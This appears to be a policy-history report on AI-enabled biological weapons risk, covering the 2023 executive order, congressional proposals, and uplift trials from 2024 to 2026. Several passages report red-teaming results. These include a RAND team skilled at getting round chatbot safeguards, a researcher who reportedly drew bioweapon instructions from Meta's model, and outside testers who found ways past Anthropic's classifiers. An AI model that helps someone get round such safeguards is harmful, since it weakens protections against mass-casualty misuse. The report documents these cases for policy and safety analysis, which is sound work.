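RAND and Anthropic are still not rival explanations, because the two organisations were connected. Casagrande's firm worked with both, and Matheny was one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, when Anthropic announced it on 19 September 2023. Evidence and worry could have passed between these organisations in either direction before anyone wrote them into a draft.

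### The criticism of the funding network

Those overlaps are the basis of a more hostile account, in which a small network with common funders steered the order towards the risk of biological catastrophe, partly to benefit the AI companies. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune two weeks before Biden signed the order, summarised a Politico report on Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with Silicon Valley money and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices and elsewhere in Washington.

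By Cruz's count, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), $10.5 million of this came in October, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. That gift probably came too late to pay for much of the work of drafting the executive order, but the rest may have come early enough.

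According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the connection went back further. Matheny founded CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Buchanan, then at CSET, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round that year.

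Cruz concluded that AI companies were "advancing their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration. Little in the order supports this part of his criticism. Its reporting duty applied only to the largest developers, and Biden placed no restrictions on open-weight models, where Anthropic's rivals had most to lose. A later rule with a lower threshold could have favoured big companies, which can absorb paperwork more easily than small ones, but Biden never issued one.

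Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied" with legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often choose people who already agree with them.

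The more credible version of the criticism is that Open Philanthropy's funding could have shaped the order without anyone issuing instructions. Open Philanthropy has separate programmes on biosecurity and on risks from advanced AI, and AI-enabled biological weapons fall under both. Paying for analysts who care about a subject increases the number of people who have a draft ready when the White House asks for one. A funder with other priorities might have produced more ready-made text on, say, workplace surveillance.

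It is hard to say how much difference this made. The order had long sections on workers, privacy and civil rights, so the attention to biology did not exclude those subjects. Government advisers had wanted mandatory DNA screening for years before the AI funding arrived, and Sherwood-Randall's concern about engineered pathogens also predated it. The network plausibly made the AI provisions on biology more detailed than they would otherwise have been, but the charge that its funders dictated them is unsupported.

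### What the testimony could have added

The best argument for the testimony's importance rests on its political effect rather than on the timing or text of the executive order. Before the hearing on 25 July, the danger was known to specialists, a few legislators and White House staff. Reuters, the Washington Post and Fox News then reported it to the general public. At the hearing, senators from both parties demanded action, and Amodei gave them dates to act by. A White House official who wanted a strong biology section in the order could now cite the coverage and the hearing to a colleague who thought the subject was science fiction.

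The testimony may also have helped the administration defend the order's legal basis. Biden imposed the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan called a "wartime authority", and critics could object that ordinary software has little to do with national defence. That objection was harder to sustain after a chief executive had testified under oath that products like his own might enable mass-casualty attacks. He had also asked for compulsory testing, so the administration could answer industry complaints by pointing to a company that wanted stricter rules.

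These are reasonable arguments about what the testimony could have done, but no drafter is known to have said that it did. An executive order also needs no votes, so bipartisan alarm matters less than it would for a bill. The White House already had its own sense of urgency. Buchanan recalled that Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had said "very early on" that the government could not move at its usual speed on AI. The order gave agencies deadlines of a few months for tasks throughout, including ones on immigration and critical infrastructure that are unrelated to the risk of a biological attack in 2025.

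A compromise between these positions is that the private briefings shaped the order and the testimony made the concern public. This fits the dates better than an account that starts at the hearing, since White House officials heard about Anthropic's findings in the spring. It also fits the company's role in the commitments. Anthropic has said that it supported including red teaming in them, and Buchanan confirms that the order built on them. The commitments are the best documented route by which Anthropic influenced the order, and they were made four days before Amodei testified.

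But the compromise gives the briefings too much credit and leaves out RAND, whose staff are the only outsiders acknowledged to have helped draft the order. It also overstates how secret the concern was, since OpenAI, Markey and Budd had already raised it in public. The testimony publicly added a date, a much larger audience and a witness whose own company had done the tests.

### Grading the claims

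| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The White House was addressing AI and biological weapons before 25 July 2023 | Documented | The commitments of 21 July; Casagrande's briefing |
| RAND staff supplied material for the order | Documented | Acknowledged by RAND; only the amount is in dispute |
| Anthropic helped to shape the red-teaming commitment that the order built on | Documented | Anthropic's own statement; Buchanan on the link to the order |
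| Open Philanthropy funded organisations close to the drafting | Documented | Its grants to RAND and CSET |
| The private briefings influenced the biological provisions | Plausible | Right audience, date and subject, but no drafter has confirmed it |
| The Nuclear Threat Initiative or Johns Hopkins influenced the screening provision | Plausible | Active on AI and biosecurity at the time |
| The testimony strengthened the case for a detailed biology section | Plausible | Wide press coverage while the drafting continued |
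| The testimony prompted the order | Unsupported | The White House had announced the order four days earlier |
| The testimony led to DNA screening | Unsupported | Amodei did not ask for it, and others had for years |
| Funders dictated the biological provisions | Unsupported | Financial ties, but no sign of instructions |

New evidence could still strengthen or weaken the plausible claims. Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its role and the names of everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. The White House's drafts would be more useful, because they would show what was in the biology section on 24 July 2023. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting Biden's records in January 2030.

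## Bills and hearings in Congress, 2023–2024

Only Congress could grant the powers over AI models and DNA sellers that Biden lacked. Between September 2023 and December 2024, two bipartisan groups of senators drew up plans for overseeing AI models, while the July 2023 bills on gene synthesis remained in committee. Neither the plans nor the bills became law. Only one of the plans came with any credit to Amodei, and it did not mention biology.

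### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In early September 2023, six weeks after Amodei testified, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a law they hoped to write. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy proposals, reproduces the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting serious incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.

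The framework covered much of what Amodei had asked for. The one large exception was that it required companies to have a testing programme but did not require their models to pass the tests. It did not mention biology, even in its section on national security, which concerned keeping AI technology from China, Russia and other adversaries.

Senator Richard Blumenthal's office wrote in *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) that the framework followed hearings with Amodei, Sam Altman and others. Blumenthal told his subcommittee on 12 September that he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. This is the clearest acknowledged link between the July hearing and any proposal in Congress, but the two senators took regulatory mechanisms from the hearing, not the forecast.

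Blumenthal also said on 12 September that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Ossoff raised the more basic question of whether the law would license training a model, selling access to it, or putting it into a product. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, supported licensing and thought the licence should mostly come before release, much as the aviation regulator certifies a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, thought the government could regulate how people used models but would struggle to regulate how they were created, because developers would go elsewhere. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said Congress was nowhere near ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected small steps, such as his own bill to tell consumers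 when a robot had produced what they were seeing.

Biology came up only briefly. Smith described a hypothetical academic who publishes a cheap model that does four things well, one of which could help create the next virus. He admitted that licensing would have trouble with such a case. Ossoff, who had asked nothing in July, came closest to Amodei's concern. He asked how any country could police a model that gave unsophisticated people access to weapons of mass destruction when people could copy it so easily. Dally agreed that most models would fit on a large USB drive. The senators spent far more time on election deepfakes, the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot, jobs at fast-food restaurants and Microsoft's business in China.

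Blumenthal and Hawley did not turn the licensing plan into a bill in 2023 or 2024. Their subcommittee was still hearing witnesses on AI oversight on 17 September 2024, as Hendrix recorded. In September 2025, they introduced a bill to evaluate advanced AI systems, and Hawley said it would guarantee "common-sense testing and oversight", according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

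### The closed forums and the Hassan–Romney hearing

On 13 September 2023 Schumer held the first of nine closed forums at which senators heard from AI executives, researchers and critics. Hawley disliked the format. The day before, he had thanked Smith for answering questions in front of the press and said this was how it should be done.

At least one biological warning from the forum became public the following week, when Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, told a Homeland Security subcommittee that a researcher at the forum had described getting Meta's model to give instructions for a biological weapon with little money and a few hours' work. Her account appears in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the record of a hearing that she held with Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, on 19 September. Like other red teaming,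 the test showed that the safeguards had failed but not that the model provided uplift.

At Hassan's hearing, unlike the one in July, the witnesses disagreed about how much a lack of information holds attackers back. Jeff Alstott of RAND said that existing AI could already assist with biological attacks and that information had been the last barrier to them. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, replied that "the information barrier is already extremely low" and that other measures, including DNA screening, probably deserved higher priority. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that the cost and complexity of making biological weapons were falling, but his own example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, had trained scientists and still failed at biological attacks in the 1990s. RAND was then running an experiment comparing teams with and without AI, which might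 have helped to settle the disagreement, but Alstott could not discuss the interim results.

In May 2024, Schumer and the three senators who ran the forums with him published a policy roadmap rather than a bill, and left the committees to draft most of the legislation (National Journal, *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*).

### Inglesby's requests

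The most precise requests on biology came at a hearing about health care on 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed the executive order. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified before a Senate health subcommittee chaired by Markey, the main sponsor of the July bills. In his written statement, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023), Inglesby praised the order and described what it could not do.

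He first asked Congress to extend the order's rule beyond recipients of federal money by letting HHS require every American buyer of synthetic DNA and RNA to use a supplier that screens orders and customers. He also wanted HHS to be able to verify compliance. He cited a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 61 per cent of Americans supported extending the rule and 12 per cent opposed it. A national law would still have had a large gap, since by his figures about 60 per cent of the gene synthesis market was outside North America.

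Second, he requested a rapid report on whether the order would adequately address the most severe biological risks. The studies Biden had ordered did not have to go to Congress and would not recommend legislation.

The third concerned AI models. The order required only reports, but he wanted Congress to require testing by everyone who developed a model with serious biological risks, including universities and individuals, and to have an agency audit the results. He had also found no clear legal authority for the government to act if a model turned out to be too dangerous to release.

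The table compares his requests with those Amodei made in July.

| | Amodei | Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible agency | NIST for measurement; any agency, new or existing, for enforcement | HHS for DNA orders; an unnamed agency for auditing models |
| Who would have new duties | AI developers | AI developers, and all US buyers of synthetic DNA and RNA |
| If a model fails its tests | The developer cannot release it | The agency tells Congress what powers it needs to respond |
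| Deadline | Two to three years, before the danger arrives | Congress should act now; no date for the danger |

Inglesby was much more exact about which powers were missing and, for DNA, who should hold them, while Amodei was clearer about the outcome he wanted. Inglesby asked for a report on the hardest question, what to do about a model that fails. Neither man proposed a standard for deciding whether a model had failed.

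Inglesby referred to the testimony only in footnotes, where he cited the Reuters article on the July hearing and Anthropic's post on red teaming to show that AI companies were worried. He was alarmed partly by early studies by outside researchers, which he had heard about in briefings and called "quite worrying", so he too was asking senators to act on evidence they could not inspect.

### What became of the July 2023 bills

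Neither chamber voted on any of the four biosecurity proposals that Markey, Budd, Eshoo and Hickenlooper had introduced before the July hearing. The proposals' best chance was the renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, because the Senate health committee had added parts of them to it. Congress let important parts of that act expire at the end of September 2023. Party leaders included a renewal in a large spending package in December 2024, then dropped it along with most of the package's other additions after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the deal.

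Meanwhile, the executive branch did part of what the bills asked through the new HHS guidance and the executive order, but only Congress could require every seller to screen orders, regardless of the customer.

Lawmakers usually use the annual defence act to pass security measures that cannot pass alone, because Congress passes one every year. The acts of December 2023 and December 2024 did not require AI developers to test for biological risk or DNA sellers to screen orders. The 2023 act addressed the security of the Pentagon's own AI systems, with a programme to reward people who found flaws in models the military was adopting.

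### The Romney group's framework and bill

Romney's focus was narrower than Blumenthal's. In April 2024 he and three colleagues, Jack Reed (a Rhode Island Democrat), Jerry Moran (a Kansas Republican) and Angus King (a Maine independent), sent Schumer's group a plan that dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They wanted Congress to consider "a permanent framework", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *Key senators issue bipartisan call for Schumer's AI working group* (2024). *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, attributed the concern to experts across government, industry and academia and did not mention Amodei.

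AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) would require developers to notify the regulator before training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the executive order's general threshold, and to get a licence before releasing it. Licences would be tiered, so a low-risk model could be released with open weights, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. The senators left four options open for the regulator: an interagency body, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency.

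They did not copy the order's much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The plan would have covered a specialised biological model only if it was as large as the biggest chatbots, which fits a worry about general assistants better than one about design tools.

The same senators, joined by Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) on 19 December 2024. They settled on the Commerce Department, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. Before releasing a model, developers would run a test designed by the office and submit the results. Officials would then have 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Developers could appeal or ask for another review.

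This proposal came closest to Amodei's request for tests that a model must pass. Officials would also have to judge a model's risk against what a person could do without a covered frontier model, a comparison that Anthropic had not made in July 2023. Read literally, that baseline includes what people could do with smaller open-weight models. As those improved, each new frontier model would seem to add less risk, even if the total danger was growing.

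The bill was softer than the April plan in that developers no longer needed a licence. Senator Maggie Hassan's office described a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The senators' findings cite the hearing of 19 September 2023, where Hassan and Romney had presided, but not the one in July. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after the bill's introduction. That Congress ended two weeks later, Romney retired, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) classes the bill as defunct.

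### Why no law followed

Most bills never become law, so the lack of a statute on AI-enabled biological attacks is less surprising than it might seem. AI bills with wider support and no connection to weapons did little better. Eight senators from both parties sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), but the Commerce Committee did not report it to the full Senate until 18 December 2024, too late for a vote. Still, senators had spoken about the danger with unusual alarm, so several explanations for the lack of a statute are worth testing against what they said.

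No senator in these hearings asked for the numbers from Anthropic's study before agreeing to act, as one should have if Amodei had withheld too much. Romney already described himself as "more terrified" than hopeful about AI, but he did not fully understand the remedies. He told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and said of the idea that senators would draft a detailed bill on them, "It is just not going to happen." More detail about the study would not have fixed that, though published evidence might have helped settle the dispute between Alstott and Murdick.

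There is better evidence that the lack of an agreed regulator held up legislation. Romney, who was confused about the issue himself, wanted to put someone in charge who could hire experts, but he could not say where in government that person should work. He thought Homeland Security already had too much to do. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a new body, while Romney's group offered four options in April 2024 and did not choose one until December. Ossoff's question about what to license was also unresolved. These disagreements caused delays, and the Romney bill ran out of time.

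Industry opposition is harder to judge from hearings, because companies do most of their lobbying elsewhere. In public, Microsoft and Anthropic wanted rules, and NVIDIA accepted licensing for some high-risk uses but resisted controls on creating models. Moran said the December bill followed feedback from the technology industry, among others, which could explain why the licence requirement became a presumption of approval. Trump's election in November, on a platform hostile to AI regulation, could explain the change equally well.

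Hassan described this crowded agenda at her hearing, saying that Congress had paid considerable attention to many risks of AI but less to catastrophic ones, such as terrorists using it to develop weapons. The session of 12 September supports her account. Klobuchar and Hawley introduced a bill on deceptive election content that day, when an election was a year away and every senator could imagine being harmed by such content.

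DNA screening legislation didn't face most of these obstacles. Markey and Inglesby both looked to HHS as the regulator, Inglesby wrote that leaders of the gene synthesis industry had joined the call for a framework, and the request was specific enough for Markey to put into a bill. The proposal still failed, so confusion about how to regulate AI can't be the whole explanation. The pandemic bill that might have carried it stalled over other matters, and the October 2023 executive order promised to cover much of the market without a vote.

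Biden signed the order after the September hearings, and it probably made legislation seem less urgent. Inglesby had warned that it left gaps only Congress could fill. The order was also easy to undo, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it. By the time Romney introduced his bill, Trump had won the election and was a month from taking office.

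## Whether the forecast came true: studies from 2024 to 2026

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By July 2025, AI models could answer written questions about laboratory virology better than most specialists, and untrained people who used them gave far better answers than people with only the internet. It is much less clear that this helps anyone do the physical work. In the largest trial in a real laboratory, untrained people with AI models were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without. But that trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

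### The first comparisons, January 2024

RAND was already comparing teams with and without AI when Jeff Alstott testified to Hassan's subcommittee in September 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cited Amodei's testimony as one of the concerns behind the study. Teams of three played attackers and wrote a plan for one of four invented scenarios. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the biological and operational scores in a way that penalised a plan for being weak in either.

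The teams with a chatbot scored slightly lower on average, by 0.22 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to use. But with only 12 teams, the study could have missed a real effect. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

The result also reflects the safeguards of summer 2023 as much as the models' knowledge. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more readily, but its users lost time checking its answers. The make-up of the team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or LLMs came last and third from last of all 15, although both had a chatbot. An extra team skilled at getting round safeguards scored highest, but the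 researchers attributed its biology score to careful reading of published papers. That team also skipped the group review, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, it would not have come first.

RAND announced that LLMs did not make biological attacks by non-state actors any more likely. Walsh (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this might be an overstatement, because the study tested only planning. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, writing that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

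The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants but took much less of their time. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Claude for Anthropic, wrote five research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Its graders did not know who had used the model.

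GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students on a ten-point scale. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". Each arm had only 25 people, so the study could detect only very large effects. Most participants finished in about three hours. OpenAI gave only the biologists a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the two gains are not comparable, and the biologists' larger gain is not evidence against Amodei's concern about people without training.

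OpenAI also found that participants could locate detailed published information online more easily than it had expected. This supports Dewey Murdick's remark to the senators that the information barrier was already extremely low.

### Models against experts on written tests

Since then, progress has been fastest on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced in 2025. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question requires picking out all the correct statements from a list of four to ten, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except an LLM or a colleague, and they got about 22 per cent right.

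*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outscored 94 per cent of those experts, even on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that Claude had gone from below the experts' score to comfortably above it within a year. Amodei had described models as unreliable two years earlier, but the best ones now did better on this test than most of the people whose expertise was supposed to be the barrier.

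They did less well on some other tests. OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) includes a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, on which all the models scored below the 42 per cent median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about know-how that people normally learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves, every model beat at least four in five of the individual experts, but none matched the 80 per cent that the experts reached by consensus.

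Developers still use the virology test, though sometimes only in part. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the Beam model's developers left out the 172 of the test's 279 questions that need images, and cautioned against reading the result as a score on the full test.

### The companies' thresholds

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that they could no longer rule out the danger Amodei had described. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protection for models that cross certain "capability thresholds". The relevant threshold, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is close to Amodei's forecast. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use CBRN weapons.

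Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, 2.53 times as much. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as much as the internet group. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

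Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but close enough to the limit that Anthropic would not rule out ASL-3. That caution was reasonable, because the groups were small and the margins of error wide (13 percentage points either way for both scores). The upper threshold made little sense for this trial, because the internet group scored 25 per cent and even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only four times.

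Other tests gave mixed results. On one automated test of multi-step virology work, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had reached ASL-3. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models for three days, thought that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but that its mistakes would still have stopped many attackers.

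Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stricter safeguards, two months before the forecast period began. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model's performance in the trials was "significantly greater" than that of Google search or earlier models. But Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards and that it might remove them later.

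OpenAI made a similar decision in July. ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, became the first product that OpenAI classified as "High" for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's policy applies that label to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but it reasoned that the small improvements in each recent model might together have reached that threshold. It also classified the reasoning version of its next main model as "High", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* in 2026, the label also covered the models available to free users.

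These classifications are weaker evidence for the forecast than they may appear. Both companies put the burden of proof on safety, so a model gets the label if they cannot show that it is harmless. OpenAI also had no new trial with people to go on. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table comparing seven developers in July 2025, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. (OpenAI had run its 100-person study, but on GPT-4.)

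Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours testing ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. They thought it would help most people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. An inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's wrong details could delay even someone with some experience by months.

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which 33 doctoral-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

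### Untrained people at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, published the broadest study of novices in February 2026. They recruited ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program but had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of questions and computer tasks, some of them for up to 13 hours. They were right just over 17 per cent of the time with an LLM and about 5 per cent of the time without one. Zhang and colleagues reported this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds, and the ratio of the percentages is about 3.5.

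Novices with LLMs scored 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without them and 22.2 per cent for experts. The pattern was similar on a harder-to-obtain test about dangerous human pathogens (41.3, 10.4 and 31.0 per cent). Experts scored highest on general molecular biology. The LLM made no significant difference in the one long virology task where everyone received the key scientific paper, which suggests that LLMs add little when people already have the right document.

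The ten non-scientists answered most of the written questions, so the results depend on a few people answering many times. The participants also knew whether they had an LLM, and some had worked on testing LLMs before. But the gap was large on most of the tests, so these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

### Untrained people in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of what people can do with the knowledge. It was a randomized controlled trial at the research organisation Active Site in Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

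The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or gave them instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used an LLM. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a laboratory study through the Forum, so it seems to have helped pay for the strongest test of its chief executive's forecast.

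Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues did see signs of a smaller benefit. In the LLM group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, one of the three core tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The LLM group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Across the four tasks that followed the initial test of basic skills, the LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

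After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It suggests that an LLM makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to narrow this range. In planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 per cent would complete the core tasks without an LLM and 40 per cent with one. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 per cent without and 27 per cent with. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

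The table shows the main comparisons between people with and without a model.

| Study | Participants | Work | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | 12 teams of three | Attack plans, scored from 1 to 9 | 3.52 | 3.30 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | Written tasks, accuracy out of 10 | Baseline | 0.88 higher (biologists), 0.25 higher (students) |
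| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Weapon acquisition plans | 25% | 63% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks, all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Results on written tasks improved sharply between 2024 and 2025, which fits with the models getting better, but the tasks and scoring also changed. Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain why one group gained so much more than the other.

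### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

One explanation is that written tests exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language, so a model that answers them well is useful to people who could ask such questions themselves, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect information on one of the harder tasks. People with LLMs first requested materials sooner than people without them but were no more likely to request the right ones.

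Some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe, such as keeping a sample uncontaminated or recognizing healthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, people with LLMs came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that an LLM would have helped. These results fit Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2023 argument about skills learned in the laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) had questioned the companies' tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the release of Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues cite them on the hands-on skills that written tests leave out.

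Alternatively, the trial may have understated what the models could do. Participants had four hours' training in using LLMs, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often beat novices using LLMs, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. More skilled users might have done better. But in the cell task, which had enough successes to analyse, heavier users of LLMs did no better than light users. This may be because getting more help from a model takes skill rather than time, or because the models had little more help to offer.

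The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that relying on unwritten know-how as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Its main example is a Norwegian extremist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can master difficult laboratory work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, because living material can die or change during the work, and one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

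The trials themselves offer better support for their view. Of Hong's 76 participants without LLMs, five completed the core tasks and more than half succeeded at growing cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. In Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory pilot, everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Unwritten know-how may therefore be a lower barrier than the critics of 2023 thought. If so, the danger is greater, but AI is less responsible for it, because some beginners can get past the barrier without AI.

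Both explanations are probably partly right. The written tests measure a real ability, but in most of them a novice can do well by copying the model's answer, while in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the advice. Hong's trial also left out things a real attacker would have to do, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining the materials and joining the separate tasks, and an LLM could help with some of these.

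The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. OpenAI's experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist. A trial of paid students is a poor way to find such people, and an effect on only a few participants would barely change the average.

### Safeguards and open-weight models

Amodei's written forecast applied only if adequate safeguards were missing. The trials by Anthropic and by Hong and colleagues met that condition, because Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its participants and Hong's participants used models without safety classifiers. Safeguards therefore can't explain why novices gained so little in the laboratory in 2025, though they do affect what the public can do with the same models.

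The stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 rely mainly on classifiers, which block a narrow range of information about biological weapons as it appears. As in 2023, Anthropic wanted to deny an attacker a long series of accurate answers, not single, widely available facts. Outside testers, whom Anthropic paid for finding weaknesses, found a few ways around the classifiers, and the company said it had found effective fixes. OpenAI also came to depend on its safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that ChatGPT agent was the first model OpenAI called safe because of its safeguards. Previously, the company had been able to say that its models lacked dangerous abilities.

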